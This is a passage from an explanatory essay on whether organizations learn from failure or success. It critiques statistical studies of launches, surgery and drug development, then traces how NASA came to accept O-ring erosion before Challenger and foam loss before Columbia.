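The result for success is the most puzzling detail. In random data, the disputed model makes past successes look harmful, but Madsen and Desai found no clear effect. Perhaps their controls removed most of the artefact, which would also make their result for failure more reliable. Or perhaps organizations did learn from success and their launches became safer, but Madsen and Desai missed this because the artefact cancelled it out. The published coefficients are compatible with both explanations.

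Anyone with the launch data could investigate this by copying the placebo test, shuffling the outcomes within each organization, refitting the full model many times, and comparing the real coefficients with those from the shuffled data. Nobody appears to have published such a test, and Madsen and Desai do not appear to have replied to the criticism. Their 2022 study is about the pace of launches, and *Competition, Procurement and Learning-By-Doing in the Space Launch Industry* uses its model to analyse mergers and government purchasing.

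Until someone runs the test, the launch study is best treated as suggestive. Failures may have taught launch organizations more than successes did, but the study's coefficients are not a reliable estimate of how much more.

### Failures that come before a more mature design

Even if the statistics were sound, some of the improvement after an early failure would have happened anyway, because rockets become more reliable as their designs mature.

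Suppose that every new rocket has a 30% chance of failure on each of its first two flights and a 5% chance on each of the next eight. Suppose also that the drop happens on a fixed schedule, whether or not any flight has failed. Nobody learns anything from failure in this example. Over many such rockets, two simple comparisons give opposite answers:

| Launches compared | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| No earlier failure of that rocket | 13.5% |
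| At least one earlier failure | 6.5% |
| Previous flight succeeded | 7.2% |
| Previous flight failed | 12.9% |

In the first two rows, risk appears to halve after a failure, but only because every maiden flight belongs in the first row, where no failure has yet happened. In the last two rows, which use a sliding window of one flight, the next flight appears more dangerous after a failure, because a flight that follows a failure is more likely to be one of the risky early ones. Bennett and Snyder's remedy therefore does not solve this problem, and can hide real learning where running totals would exaggerate it.

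The industry's history gives the alternative explanation some support. *Understanding the Dynamics of Innovation in the Orbital Launch Vehicle Industry* (Nair and Davidian, 2013) describes a shift from better designs, such as the space shuttle in the 1980s, to better production processes, which made rockets like the Falcon 9 cheaper and more reliable. But some of these innovations may have come from failure investigations, so a researcher who removes all the effects of a maturing design may also remove some of the learning from failure.

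### Surgeons and drug developers

The heart surgery study that found surgeons learned more from their own successes than from their own failures also used the disputed model. *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, by KC, Staats and Gino, analysed 6,516 heart operations by 71 surgeons in Massachusetts between 1999 and 2009. The surgeons were learning to operate on a beating heart instead of stopping it first. The outcome was whether the patient died in hospital, and the model included running totals of each surgeon's successes and failures.

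Each earlier death among a surgeon's own patients was associated with 19% higher odds of another, and each earlier success with 0.7% lower odds. A surgeon's own failures became more useful as their successes accumulated. Deaths among colleagues' patients at the same hospital were associated with 3.5% lower odds, though this result was only weakly significant. In one passage of their review, Dahlin and colleagues misreport the study as finding that surgeons' own past failures improved their later results.

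Bennett and Snyder list this study among those that use the disputed model, but the artefact is a poor explanation for its main result. The artefact would make a surgeon's failures look helpful and successes harmful, and KC and colleagues found the reverse. It may have hidden part of the effect. But the result does not show that surgeons ignore their failures. A surgeon whose skills are declining, or who has begun to take sicker patients than the records show, would also have more deaths after the first.

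A later study suggests that the number of failures matters. Lee and Park (2024), in *Giving up learning from failures*, followed 307 heart surgeons at 133 Californian hospitals from 2003 to 2018. As their failures accumulated, the surgeons improved up to a point and then got worse. According to Davis, in *Tepper School Study Finds Not All Failures Lead to Learning*, that point came later for surgeons with elite training or certified expertise. Lee and Park think that each failure gives surgeons more to learn from but reduces their motivation to learn, and that the loss of motivation eventually outweighs the added opportunity to learn.

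Lee and Park also rely on a running total of failures. If their model includes a total of successes or operations too, the artefact could explain some of the early improvement. But the artefact makes additional failures look helpful, so it would not easily explain the later decline. That decline may be specific to surgery. As Lee and Park acknowledge, a patient's death is likely to cause stronger emotions than most failures at work, and some deaths are beyond the surgeon's control.

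*The Impact of Failure and Success Experience on Drug Development*, a study of biotechnology firms, also uses a method close to the disputed one, but it counts failures at each stage of development separately. A typical increase (one standard deviation) in a firm's experience of late failures reduced the chance that its next drug would fail from 95% to 93%. An increase of one standard deviation in success experience reduced it from 94% to 89%. The artefact could have contributed to the result for failures but not to the larger result for successes, which is again the opposite of what the artefact would produce.

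The result for success has other weaknesses. It was no longer statistically significant once the model included other firms' successes in the same area of medicine, so a firm's record may partly reflect that drugs in its field were starting to work. The main analysis also used only 79 of the 904 organizations in the data, because it had to leave out those whose projects had all ended the same way. Most drug projects fail, so many of the excluded organizations had probably never brought a drug to market.

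| Study | Finding | Could the artefact explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Madsen and Desai, rocket launches | Failures help, successes have no clear effect | Possibly the result for failures |
| Bennett and Snyder, liver transplants | No sign of rapid learning from failure | No, they used a sliding window |
| KC and colleagues, heart surgery | Own successes help, own failures do not | Unlikely, the result runs the other way |
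| Lee and Park, heart surgery | Failures help up to a point | Possibly the improvement, but not the decline |
| *The Impact of Failure and Success Experience on Drug Development* | Successes help more than late failures | Possibly the result for failures, but not for successes |

The drug study suggests that its result differs from the launch study's because people pay more attention to rare outcomes. Most launches succeed, but only about 15% of the drugs in its data reached the market, so the rare outcome is failure for launches and success for drugs. This does not explain the result for the Massachusetts surgeons, whose successes were associated with better results even though most of their patients survived.

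## Challenger: how safe returns made seal damage acceptable

Launch statistics record only the outcome of each attempt, but for the space shuttle, much of what people concluded from those outcomes is also documented. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, on the programme's 25th mission, killing all seven crew members. According to the Presidential Commission's *Report to the President* (1986), the 24 earlier missions, flown over 57 months, had all returned safely. But on many of them hot gas had reached the kind of seal whose failure destroyed Challenger, and NASA and its contractor knew this and continued the flights.

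The Commission is often called the Rogers Commission, after its chairman, William Rogers. It published memos, meeting charts and testimony that let readers follow what people at NASA and the contractor thought after each flight.

### A joint that opened when it should have closed

Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters from steel segments that crews stacked at the launch site. Engineers called the joints between these segments field joints, and a separate joint attached the nozzle. Each joint had two O-rings, thin rubber rings meant to stop hot gas from escaping, and a layer of putty to shield them from the heat. At ignition, the rising pressure was supposed to push the primary ring into the gap between the metal parts. If that ring failed to seal, the secondary ring was supposed to take over. Neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings, so any burn on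 them was an anomaly.

In a 1977 test, Thiokol filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times its operating pressure. The case held, but the metal parts of the joint, which were designed to press together, bent away from each other by up to 0.052 inches (1.3 mm). This loosened the rings just when they had to seal. Thiokol's engineers did not think the bending would cause significant problems and planned no further tests of it.

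Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, disagreed. One of them, Leon Ray, wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He then drafted two memos, which his branch chief signed in January 1978 and January 1979. The first warned of hot gas leaks and catastrophic failure, and the second called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". The Presidential Commission found no reply to either memo, and Thiokol apparently never received copies. Staff at an O-ring manufacturer told Ray in 1979 that the gap was larger than any they had dealt with.

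In 1980 a NASA panel asked for full-scale motor firings at temperatures from 40 to 90°F (4 to 32°C). The booster programme answered that the tests it had already done or planned were enough.

Another rocket's success may have helped the flawed design survive before the shuttle had any safe flights of its own. Thiokol had based its joint on that of the Titan III, one of the most reliable solid rockets ever built, and in 1982 it cited the Titan's history as a reason to keep the design. But the Titan's insulation fitted tightly enough to keep most of the gas away from its O-ring, while the shuttle's O-rings had only putty in front of them and had to withstand the full pressure.

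### How erosion acquired an acceptable limit

NASA recovered the boosters from the sea for reuse, so engineers could take the joints apart after each flight. If the boosters had been expendable, NASA would have known only that the launches had succeeded. After the second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded the primary ring of a field joint to a depth of 0.053 inches. This was the deepest erosion they found on a field joint's primary ring in any booster they recovered.

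Before every launch, NASA held a flight readiness review, a formal series of meetings to certify the vehicle. Thiokol briefed Marshall, Marshall briefed the shuttle programme's managers, and the series ended with a meeting at headquarters about ten days before launch. Nobody raised the erosion at any level of the third flight's review. Marshall also failed to enter the erosion in its problem-tracking system, where someone would have had to resolve it.

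In December 1982, after further tests, Marshall's managers accepted that the secondary ring might not seal once the joint had opened. They reclassified the joint as a part with no reliable backup whose failure could destroy the vehicle. Programme rules required a backup, so the joint needed a waiver, which headquarters approved in March 1983, a week before the sixth flight. Michael Weeks, who signed it, told the Presidential Commission that people in the programme thought the boosters were among the least worrying parts of the shuttle. Several managers still believed the secondary ring would work in all but a few cases.

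The boosters from the tenth flight, in February 1984, had erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint. This time Thiokol filed a problem report. Its engineers thought jets of hot gas were passing through small holes in the putty. They calculated that a jet could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still sealed at three times the pressure inside a burning motor.

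At the headquarters review on 30 March, managers approved the next flight while "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". The argument for flying included a proposed cause, a calculation and an experiment, so it was more careful than pointing to the last safe return. But the design had allowed no erosion at all, and the managers now asked only whether erosion would stay below a limit.

Part of the damage came from a safety check. After assembling a joint, crews pumped air between the two rings to see whether they leaked. At low pressure, the putty could hold the air in even if a ring leaked, so Thiokol and NASA raised the pressure. The higher pressure made more holes in the putty, which let hot gas through at ignition. At the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% to 56% after the first increase, and to 88% after the second. Engineers at both organizations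 knew this but kept the higher pressure because it gave them more confidence that each ring could seal.

### Cold weather and a seal that failed

The 15th flight, on 24 January 1985, was the coldest so far, with the joints at 53°F (12°C). Gas leaked past the primary rings of two field joints, and for the first time a secondary ring showed signs of heat. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, said the grease between the rings had turned as black as coal.

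Boisjoly explained to the Presidential Commission why a leak was worse than the earlier erosion. The calculated limit of 0.090 inches applied to a ring that had already sealed and was then hit by a jet of gas. If the ring had not yet sealed, gas flowed around it and removed rubber much faster, so the ring had to seal before it burned away.

Thiokol told Marshall in February that cold had made the leak more likely and that the next flight might have the same problem. It still concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". At the next level of the review, Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, presented an 18-page analysis that highlighted temperature. By the headquarters meeting on 21 February, the analysis had shrunk to one chart that left temperature out. The chart listed two reasons for accepting the risk: the short exposure to hot gas and the backup ring, which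 NASA had officially stopped counting on two years earlier.

Thiokol then tested how quickly a compressed O-ring could spring back as the metal moved away from it. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. Thiokol said that in flight, the secondary ring had only a slight chance of sealing once about a third of a second had passed after ignition.

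The 17th flight, in April, was a near miss. When engineers opened one of its nozzle joints in June, they found that the primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches of rubber, almost twice the supposed maximum. The secondary ring had also eroded, but it had held. In July Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, meant to stop flights until engineers had solved the problem or shown that it would not recur. He then waived it for each of the next six flights.

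Mulloy reasoned that the leak check on the nozzle joint had been too weak to reveal a faulty ring, and that crews would now use a higher pressure. They already used that pressure on the field joints, so he imposed no constraint there. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, pointed out that if the erosion calculation had failed for the nozzle joint, managers should also have doubted it for the field joints. Mulloy's explanation for one bad ring was plausible, but it did not make the calculation behind the earlier approvals reliable again.

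Boisjoly warned Thiokol's head of engineering on 31 July that the same failure in a field joint could kill the crew. In August, Thiokol and Marshall gave headquarters a detailed history of the damage. They called for faster work on a remedy, but said it was safe to continue flying if ground crews followed the leak-check and assembly rules. The Presidential Commission later concluded that this briefing was detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight.

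Thiokol set up a task force and listed 43 possible designs for the field joint. By October, its engineers were complaining of delays and lack of support. Robert Ebeling, one of the managers involved, began a report with the word "HELP!" He told colleagues that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint, but later admitted to the Commission that he had not told "the right people".

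In December, Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for a long time. Thiokol's Brian Russell wrote a letter asking for the O-ring problem to be closed, although work on it continued. When Rogers asked him why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's tracking staff marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's last launch. Mulloy said this was an error, but because of it, the constraint did not come up as an open problem in the final readiness review.

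### What the undamaged flights revealed about cold

On 27 January, with very cold weather forecast for the next morning, Thiokol advised NASA in writing not to launch below 53°F. Its managers withdrew the advice after a long teleconference with Marshall, although its engineers still objected. The Presidential Commission found that the officials who made the final decision to launch did not know about the original advice or the engineers' continuing opposition.

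Thiokol's limit of 53°F was the joint temperature on the coldest earlier flight. So even when it warned against a colder launch, Thiokol used past safe returns to decide which temperatures were acceptable, though the 53°F flight had suffered some of the worst seal damage.

The participants compared the temperatures of only the flights with damaged seals. They left out the undamaged flights, all of which had launched at 66°F or above. For the field joints, the temperatures of the damaged flights were 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. On their own, these show no clear pattern, and the damage at 75°F seems to count against cold as the explanation.

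The Presidential Commission counted damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. These figures match the field-joint results in its flight table, except that the boosters from one warm flight sank and could not be inspected, so the warm-flight count should be three of 19. The table below, compiled from the Commission's data, also shows how the result changes under two other choices of which flights and joints to count.

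| What is counted | Damaged flights, 63°F or below | Damaged flights, 66°F or above |
|---|---|---|
| Field joints only | 4 of 4 | 3 of 19 |
| Field joints, flights with the 200 psi leak check | 4 of 4 | 2 of 11 |
| Field or nozzle joints | 4 of 4 | 10 of 19 |

If temperature had no effect, there would be only about a one in 250 chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damaged field joints. The pattern also holds among just the flights that had the stronger leak check, so that check does not explain it. But if nozzle joints are included, the chance that all four cold flights would have damage even if temperature had no effect rises to about one in nine. An analyst who did not separate the two kinds of joint could easily have missed the link between cold and damage.

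These odds also overstate the evidence, because the line between cold and warm was drawn after looking at the data. Thiokol had fired three motors on the ground at 40, 45 and 49°F without damaging the seals. The Presidential Commission criticized these tests because Thiokol fired the motors horizontally, not vertically as in flight. Still, someone in the teleconference could reasonably have seen the results as evidence against a temperature effect.

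The bench tests make the link much more convincing because they provide a physical reason why cold rings would seal badly. Together with the full flight record, they gave NASA good reason to delay the launch.

Three statisticians, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, published a fuller analysis in 1989. Using the 23 earlier flights with inspection results, they estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 31°F (−1°C), the joint temperature at Challenger's launch. Waiting until the joints reached 60°F would have cut the estimate to about 2%. The 13% figure is uncertain because no shuttle had flown within 22 degrees of 31°F, so they had to extend the trend well beyond the data. Cherry, in *Challenger*, uses the analysis to teach students that judging a trend from only part of the data can be misleading.

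Analysts could use the flights without seal damage to learn how cold affected the seals, but only when they recorded the conditions of each launch and compared these flights with the damaged ones. The damaged flights alone could not supply this information, and neither could the number of safe returns.

### Feynman on safety margins and the odds of disaster

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, attacked the idea that surviving damage proves there is a margin of safety. He explained that officials had claimed a safety factor of three because erosion on the coldest earlier flight reached only one-third of the ring's radius, while in an experiment a ring had failed only when the cut was a full radius deep.

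Engineers normally use a safety factor to cover unexpected loads or weak materials. A designer might build a bridge to carry three times its expected load without damage. If a beam cracks one-third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. Likewise, the O-rings were not designed to erode, so any erosion meant the joint was not working as intended.

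The calculated limit was also much less certain than it looked. In the model, erosion varied as the heat reaching the ring raised to the power 0.58, an exponent obtained by fitting a line to data on a similar material. Some of the data points were twice as high as the line and others half as high. Feynman therefore thought that erosion could reasonably be twice as deep as predicted from this cause alone. Doubling the 0.090-inch maximum gives 0.180 inches, well above the 0.125-inch cut that was the deepest with which a ring had sealed in Thiokol's tests.

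The margin also depended on which figures managers compared. Mulloy told the Presidential Commission that rings could seal after losing 0.125 inches and that the worst field-joint erosion was 0.053 inches, a safety factor of about two and a half. But a Commission official reminded him that earlier readiness reviews had compared a possible loss of 0.090 inches with a tested limit of 0.095. Mulloy agreed that this left a margin of only about 5%.

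According to Feynman, NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

Twenty-four safe returns could not show which estimate was right. A vehicle with a 1 in 100 chance of failure would complete 24 flights without loss 79% of the time, and one with a 1 in 100,000 chance would almost always do so. After 24 flights without loss, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 11.7%, far above both estimates. Feynman therefore relied on anomalies and the record of other rockets. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fair estimate for mature rockets, and that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000.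 The shuttle had two boosters, which doubled the risk of a booster failure.

NASA officials replied that these figures came from uncrewed rockets, and that they preferred engineering judgement to numerical probabilities for crewed flight. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes NASA's former head of reliability, Will Willoughby, as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything." Feynman asked why the managers' estimate was so far from the engineers' if NASA trusted engineering judgement.

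The 24 safe returns contained even less evidence about damaged seals than their number suggests, because only seven of those flights had known damage to a field joint. If the chance of disaster was the same on each of the seven, surviving all of them puts a 95% upper bound of 35% on that chance, so they could not rule out a one-in-three chance of losing the shuttle on such a flight.

Feynman found a similar decline in standards for the shuttle's main engines. The original rule required two sample engines to run without failure for twice the operating time being certified. When cracks appeared in the turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made that figure the limit, so a blade could run for as long as one that had already cracked. Officials defended this by counting only a complete fracture as a failure.

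The engines are also an example of learning from failure. Of about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 came in the first half. Feynman credited the engineers with studying each failure closely and building special tests to find its cause. Some of the drop may reflect a maturing design, but the engineers could point to faults they had fixed, which the booster managers could not.

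### Fine-tuning, and three theories of past success

Feynman compared flying with eroded seals to Russian roulette, where surviving one shot is little comfort before the next. The comparison assumes that the risk stays the same. Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger*, describe this as one of three theories people may hold about what a success implies:

- The chance of success on the next attempt does not change, as with repeated throws of a die.
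- Success makes the next success less likely, because people relax or cut their margins, while failure leads them to correct mistakes.
- Success makes the next success more likely, because it is evidence of skill or a sound design, while failure is evidence of the opposite.

The readiness reviews relied largely on the belief that success predicts more success. Each safe flight supports this belief, but one more adds little after many others. With the Jeffreys prior, the estimated failure rate drops from 2.1% after 23 successful flights to 2.0% after 24. Evidence from the same flight that a seal had burned could easily have outweighed this small gain.

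Starbuck and Milliken think success also changes how people run the system. Engineers and managers have partly conflicting goals, and both try to learn from experience. Repeated success makes existing precautions look excessive, so they make small adjustments to save money or improve performance. Starbuck and Milliken call this fine-tuning and argue that it lowers the chance of success until a serious failure occurs.

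A NASA (2013) magazine article describes a similar cycle in the history of rocketry. Engineers and managers cut back on costly checks, and overconfidence made the cuts worse. Failures followed, and then renewed interest in reliability. The article draws on the engineer Henry Petroski, who argued that success encourages designers to reduce margins to make their designs cheaper and more elegant.

Some of the shuttle's history fits this well. NASA cut its orbital test programme from six flights to four and then declared the shuttle operational. It introduced a lighter booster case on the sixth flight and planned to run the main engines at higher power to carry heavier payloads.

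The seal damage fits the idea of a gradual decline in standards less well. The joint had opened the wrong way since 1977, before any shuttle flights could make people confident. The stronger leak check made damage more common, but it was meant to make the joint safer. The final launch was also far colder than any before it, so the risk that day was probably much higher than on earlier flights, whether or not standards had declined.

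The claim that fine-tuning continues until a serious failure is also hard to test, because if an organization has not yet had one, it is always possible to say that the process is unfinished. Thiokol was working on new joint designs before the accident but did not treat the problem as urgent enough to stop flying. This suggests that people can recognize a declining margin without a disaster, even if they don't stop to fix it.

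### Normalization of deviance and its critics

In her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how NASA came to accept seal damage through the normalization of deviance, in which people come to see an anomaly as normal because it has done no harm so far. Engineers saw unexpected damage, analysed it, and concluded that the risk was acceptable. The next review started from that conclusion, so slightly worse damage could look like a small change from what NASA had already approved. Vaughan argued that managers had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives or broken the rules to keep to the schedule.

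Thiokol and Marshall held meetings, ran tests, calculated limits and wrote formal justifications for flying, so this differs from complacency. If Vaughan is right, telling staff to be more vigilant or to follow procedure would not have solved the problem, because they came to accept the damage by following procedure. In *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (1997), Vaughan applied her findings to wildfire crews, arguing that conditions before a crisis affect the risky decisions people make during it.

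*Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that Vaughan also used the term "structural secrecy" for the way NASA's layers of administration kept information from those who needed it. The 18-page analysis that became a single chart is a good example. Headquarters could miss the temperature problem without anyone intending to hide it.

The record supports much, but not all, of this account. Thiokol's bench tests in early 1985 and its engineers' warnings show that some people had never accepted the damage as normal, or no longer did. The organizations also did not always follow their rules. NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the shuttle programme's managers, but the Presidential Commission found that senior managers apparently did not know about this one. It also found no record of a waiver for the final flight.

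The Commission judged the managers more harshly than Vaughan did. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were dangerous, and failed to prevent a predictable accident. On this view, they were at fault for how they handled the warnings, even if most of their decisions went through the proper meetings.

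Other accounts put more weight on pressure from above. Eleazer argues in *Launch failures* that the shuttle had to work because NASA had been promising for more than a decade that it would. On this account, managers were under too much pressure to deal with the engineers' concerns properly, so they "managed" the problem away instead of fixing it. In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, Slater and Pomeroy (2024) trace the pressure to Congress and the White House, which expected frequent flights in return for their funding. They think managers at each level softened the engineers' warnings to suit these goals.

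Slater and Pomeroy also object to the popularity of Vaughan's phrase, arguing that a catchy label can hide a disaster's full context, including the personalities and political conditions involved. This is a fair criticism of people who use the phrase as a complete explanation. It applies less to Vaughan's own work, which treats pressure to keep flying as part of NASA's culture and covers the organizational structure that Slater and Pomeroy describe.

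Pressure and normalization can also reinforce each other. A manager who needs to launch has a reason to prefer the most reassuring explanation of a damaged seal, and a safe return makes that explanation easier to defend at the next review. The documents show the arguments managers used but are weaker evidence of their motives. We cannot tell from them whether Mulloy and his colleagues would have grounded the shuttle after the failed nozzle seal if the schedule had been less demanding.

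## Columbia and Starliner: whether the lessons of Challenger lasted

The shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven crew members. It was the first shuttle lost since Challenger, after 87 successful flights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traced the accident to a piece of insulating foam that fell from the fuel tank during launch and broke open the front edge of the left wing. NASA had seen foam fall from the same place before and kept flying, much as it had with damaged O-rings before Challenger.

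Columbia therefore tests the claim that organizations remember what they learn from failure. Madsen and Desai estimated that 89% of the knowledge from a failure survives each year, which would have left NASA with only 14% of what it learned from Challenger by 2003, 17 years later. But their rate is an average, and NASA's record suggests that some lessons hardly fade, while others fade quickly or are never learned.

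### What NASA changed after Challenger

NASA did not fly another shuttle until September 1988, after it had redesigned the booster's field joint. A metal lip now stopped the two sides of the joint from spreading apart under pressure, a third O-ring added another seal, and heaters kept the rings warm. NASA also set up a safety office at headquarters that reported directly to the head of the agency, as the Presidential Commission had recommended.

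No booster joint failed in the 110 flights the shuttle made between the Challenger accident and its retirement in 2011. On Columbia's last flight, the booster motors met all their performance specifications, according to *Re-usable Solid Rocket Motor*, a technical report on the accident. The flight record alone is weak evidence that the new joints were safer. If the old and new joints had been equally risky, a single failure in 135 flights would still have had about a one in five chance of falling among the 25 flown with the old joints. The physical evidence is stronger, because the redesign removed the movement that had loosened the old seals.

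The organizational changes achieved less. According to *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003), a chapter of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, the shuttle's safety staff failed to assess anomalies adequately. They often accepted critical risks without supporting evidence, even when they had the tools to get it.

### How foam loss became a maintenance matter

The shuttle's external tank held extremely cold fuel and oxygen under a layer of foam. Near the top, two foam wedges called bipod ramps covered the fittings that held the nose of the orbiter, the winged part that carried the crew. The design specifications did not allow foam to come off and hit the orbiter.

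In her chapter of *NASA Cultures*, Vaughan explains why NASA tolerated foam damage from the start. Designers had expected launch and flight to damage some of the orbiter's heat-shield tiles, so they budgeted for replacements. When engineers found tiles damaged by foam after the first flight in 1981, they treated the damage as a repair job. The O-ring problem had led to years of memos expressing concern, but Vaughan found no similar record for foam. Foam is therefore an even clearer case of the normalization of deviance, since hardly anyone seems to have needed persuading that the damage was acceptable.

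NASA had a formal procedure for such events. Once managers logged an In-Flight Anomaly, someone had to solve the problem before the next launch or show that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew. The table shows what happened after each known loss of foam from the left bipod ramp, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board.

| Launch | Orbiter | Foam lost | NASA's response |
|---|---|---|---|
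| June 1983 | Challenger | 19 × 12 inches | Logged an anomaly and closed it after repairing the orbiter |
| January 1990 | Columbia | Part of a hole up to 28 inches wide | Logged an anomaly and made vent holes in nearby foam |
| June 1992 | Columbia | 26 × 10 inches | Logged two anomalies and closed both without a fix |
| October 1992 | Columbia | 8 × 4 inches | Did not notice |
| March 1994 | Columbia | 3 × 1 inches | Did not notice |
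| October 2002 | Atlantis | 12 × 5 × 4 inches | Ordered a study but logged no anomaly |
| January 2003 | Columbia | The piece that broke the wing | Logged an anomaly |

The procedure did not require anyone to stop the foam from falling. In 1983, NASA closed the problem just by repairing the tiles. In 1990, engineers guessed that trapped gas had pushed the foam off, so they made holes to let the gas escape, but NASA was still studying this explanation 13 years later. The foam loss in June 1992 caused the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. One office closed its anomaly by calling the damage an accepted risk, which acknowledged that there was a risk, while another decided that foam loss was not a safety issue at all.

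Seven losses is probably an undercount. NASA had usable pictures of the left ramp from only 72 of the shuttle's 113 flights, and the ramp lost foam on about 10% of those 72. At that rate, it would have lost foam on about 11 of the 113 flights, four more than the known total. Five of the seven known losses were on Columbia. The Board attributed this mainly to better photographic coverage of that orbiter, but coverage may not be the whole explanation. Columbia made just over a third of the flights with pictures, and by chance alone it would have had at least five of the seven losses only about one time in twenty.

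Debris from elsewhere also hit the orbiters. In December 1988, on the second flight after Challenger, a large piece struck Atlantis about 85 seconds after launch. Mission Control asked the crew to inspect the tiles the next day with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm. The commander, Robert "Hoot" Gibson, later said that Atlantis looked as if someone had fired a shotgun at it. Atlantis returned safely, and in this case NASA had at least checked for damage while the crew were in orbit.

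### Atlantis, then Endeavour, then Columbia

Atlantis launched again on 7 October 2002. A piece of the left bipod ramp came off 33 seconds into the flight and hit the ring that joined the tank to one of the boosters, leaving a hole about 4 inches wide and 3 inches deep in the ring's insulation. NASA's photo analysts recommended logging an In-Flight Anomaly, as the agency had done after every earlier bipod ramp loss it knew about.

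This time the shuttle's managers refused. They told the team responsible for the tank to find the cause and propose a remedy by 5 December. The next shuttle was due to launch on 10 November, so they had decided to fly before they had an answer. They later moved the deadline to after Columbia's planned return, which allowed a second flight before the answer was due.

That next shuttle was Endeavour. The University of Colorado Denver's 2010 press release on the launch study wrongly describes Columbia as the next shuttle to fly after Atlantis. Because Endeavour flew in between, NASA had two formal chances to reconsider the foam, one before Endeavour's launch and one before Columbia's.

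The first was Endeavour's flight readiness review on 31 October. Jerry Smelser, who managed the tank project, presented the case for flying, which included these points:

- Foam had never caused dangerous damage to an orbiter in 112 flights, including three with known losses from a bipod ramp.
- The design of the ramp had not changed for many flights.
- Workers with more than 20 years' experience had applied the foam.
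- The chance of losing foam was no higher or lower than before.

The second point was false, because NASA had changed the ramp's design. The last was not reassuring, because foam had just come off. The 112 flights were also weak evidence about the danger because, as with the O-rings, only the flights with a known problem tested it. With three safe returns after foam loss, the 95% upper bound on the chance of disaster after such a loss is 63%. Six such losses had actually occurred by then, but even six safe returns only lower the bound to 39%.

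NASA's headquarters safety office told the meeting there was a 99% chance that the same area would not shed foam. The office seems to have counted one loss on 61 flights with two ramps each, or 0.8% per ramp. The Board objected that no one had ever seen the right ramp lose foam, that the count left out three earlier losses, and that it treated flights without pictures as undamaged.

The managers agreed to call foam an accepted risk and approved the flight. According to CBS News, internal documents show that officials were already investigating a problem they found frustrating and recurrent when they decided not to delay. The schedule probably also influenced the decision. Waiting beyond early December would have kept the International Space Station crew in orbit past its 180-day limit and delayed the planned launch of Node 2, a new section of the station. Endeavour launched at night and nobody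 got pictures of the tank, so the shuttle's safe return did not even show whether the ramp had stayed intact.

The second chance was Columbia's own readiness review. Its documents do not mention the loss on Atlantis, because the rules required discussion of open anomalies but not open actions. Before Challenger's last launch, Marshall's staff had marked the O-ring problem closed while engineers were still working on it. In both cases, a decision about paperwork kept an unsolved problem out of the final review. NASA had not learned this lesson, even though the Presidential Commission had documented it in detail.

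### Sixteen days in orbit

The foam hit Columbia 82 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003. Engineers at Marshall noticed the strike on video the next morning, and colleagues at the Kennedy Space Center found it on sharper film within an hour, according to Spaceflight Now's *Decision-making during the flight*, which reprints the Board's account. NASA then had 15 days to find out how badly the foam had damaged the wing.

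NASA did not find out during the flight how badly the wing was damaged. Engineers asked for pictures of it from the US military, but managers did not obtain them. Columbia was not carrying the robotic arm that the crew of Atlantis had used to inspect their tiles. Boeing engineers estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater. Brown, a historian of technology, argues that they did not know the model's limits, partly because computers had made such calculations harder to inspect.

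The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that management's belief that foam could not hurt the orbiter, and the need to stay on schedule, had outweighed the engineers' concerns. Managers also assumed that they could do nothing for the crew even if the wing was damaged. The Board examined possible repairs and a rescue by another shuttle, and thought either might have brought the crew home. Trying either would have required looking at the wing first.

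The approval of Endeavour's flight made it easier for managers not to check Columbia for damage. They had already accepted the argument that foam loss was a matter for repairs between flights, and they put the strike on Columbia in the same category. Several later said that accepting that argument had been a serious error.

### Fixes that lasted and habits that did not

There is some evidence that NASA learned to be careful after Challenger and then forgot. It checked Atlantis for debris damage in 1988 but did not get pictures of Columbia in 2003. It logged the known losses of bipod foam as anomalies in 1990 and 1992, but not in 2002.

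But NASA may never have learned some of the lessons of Challenger. It had closed the first bipod anomaly in 1983 by repairing tiles, and it accepted the 1992 foam loss without a fix less than four years after the shuttle returned to service. Vaughan, drawing on the Board's conclusions, writes that NASA never corrected the organizational causes of Challenger. If she is right, NASA had no such corrections to lose by 2003, and Columbia is weak evidence of how long lessons last once an organization has learned them.

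NASA did stop flights over other problems. Vaughan gives the example of a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, which everyone could see was dangerous. NASA was less willing to stop flights for ambiguous damage that the shuttle had survived before. A history told through two accidents will include more problems of the second kind, so it may make NASA look more forgetful than it was.
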